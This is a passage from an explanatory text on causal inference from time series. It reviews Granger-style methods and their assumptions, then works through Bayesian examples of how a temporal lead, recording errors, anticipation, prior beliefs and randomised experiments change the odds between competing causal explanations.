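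GRACE scored a perfect 1 on the simulated data described above and 0.90 on the river data with the missing source. But the simulation closely matched GRACE's assumptions, and the river data used floods and dry periods only as proxies for interventions. The proof also assumes that interventions change existing links without creating new ones, and that the contribution of hidden causes stays the same. Performance fell sharply in a simulation where the recorded series strongly influenced the hidden cause.

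*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) covers recordings that measure a system only indirectly, such as brain scans. Its method first estimates the underlying process and then looks for links there. Those links can be interpreted as causal only if the method's equations describe real mechanisms, so researchers still need outside knowledge of how the system works.

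### How far a lead should move belief

A lead can still count as evidence when nobody can confirm these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that X leads Y with a probability of 0.9 if X causes Y, 0.1 if Y causes X, and 0.5 if they have a common cause. A lead then favours "X causes Y" over "Y causes X" by 0.9 / 0.1, or 9 to 1, but over a common cause by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

Poor recording and anticipation make timing weaker evidence even for deciding whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose the recording reverses the true order one time in five. The probability that X appears to lead then falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if X causes Y, and rises from 0.1 to 0.26 if Y causes X. Anticipation can make X respond before Y happens, as share prices do before dividends are paid. If this occurs in half of the cases where Y causes X, and X leads in 90% of that half, the overall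 probability that X leads when Y causes X rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even with accurate recording.

| Situation | Odds against "Y causes X" | Odds against a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clean recording, no anticipation | 9 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Recording reverses one order in five | 2.8 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Anticipation in half of the cases | 1.8 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Both | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The conclusion also depends on how likely each explanation seemed beforehand. If the chances were 20% that X causes Y, 20% that Y causes X and 60% that they share a common cause, a clean lead by X raises the first to 36% and lowers the second to 4%. The chance of a common cause stays at 60%.

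Recording the same pair again adds little, because the lead will probably recur whichever explanation is right. The figure of 0.5 also applies only if nobody chose the pair because X was already known to lead. Economists who search hundreds of series for leading indicators will mostly find series that lead, so the probability of a lead under a common cause could be close to 1, and the lead would then be almost no evidence that X causes Y.

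Measuring the most likely common cause and including it in the forecast can help more. Suppose X still improves the forecast of Y after this is done, and that the probability of this result is 0.9 if X causes Y but 0.3 if they only share a cause. X might still improve the forecast in the second case because the analyst measured the common cause badly or chose the wrong one. The odds of "X causes Y" against a common cause then rise from 36:60 to 108:60, or 1.8 to 1.

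A randomised experiment is usually much stronger evidence. If it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of X on Y and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result favours "X causes Y" over both alternatives by 16 to 1. That would raise the probability that X causes Y from 36% to 90%.
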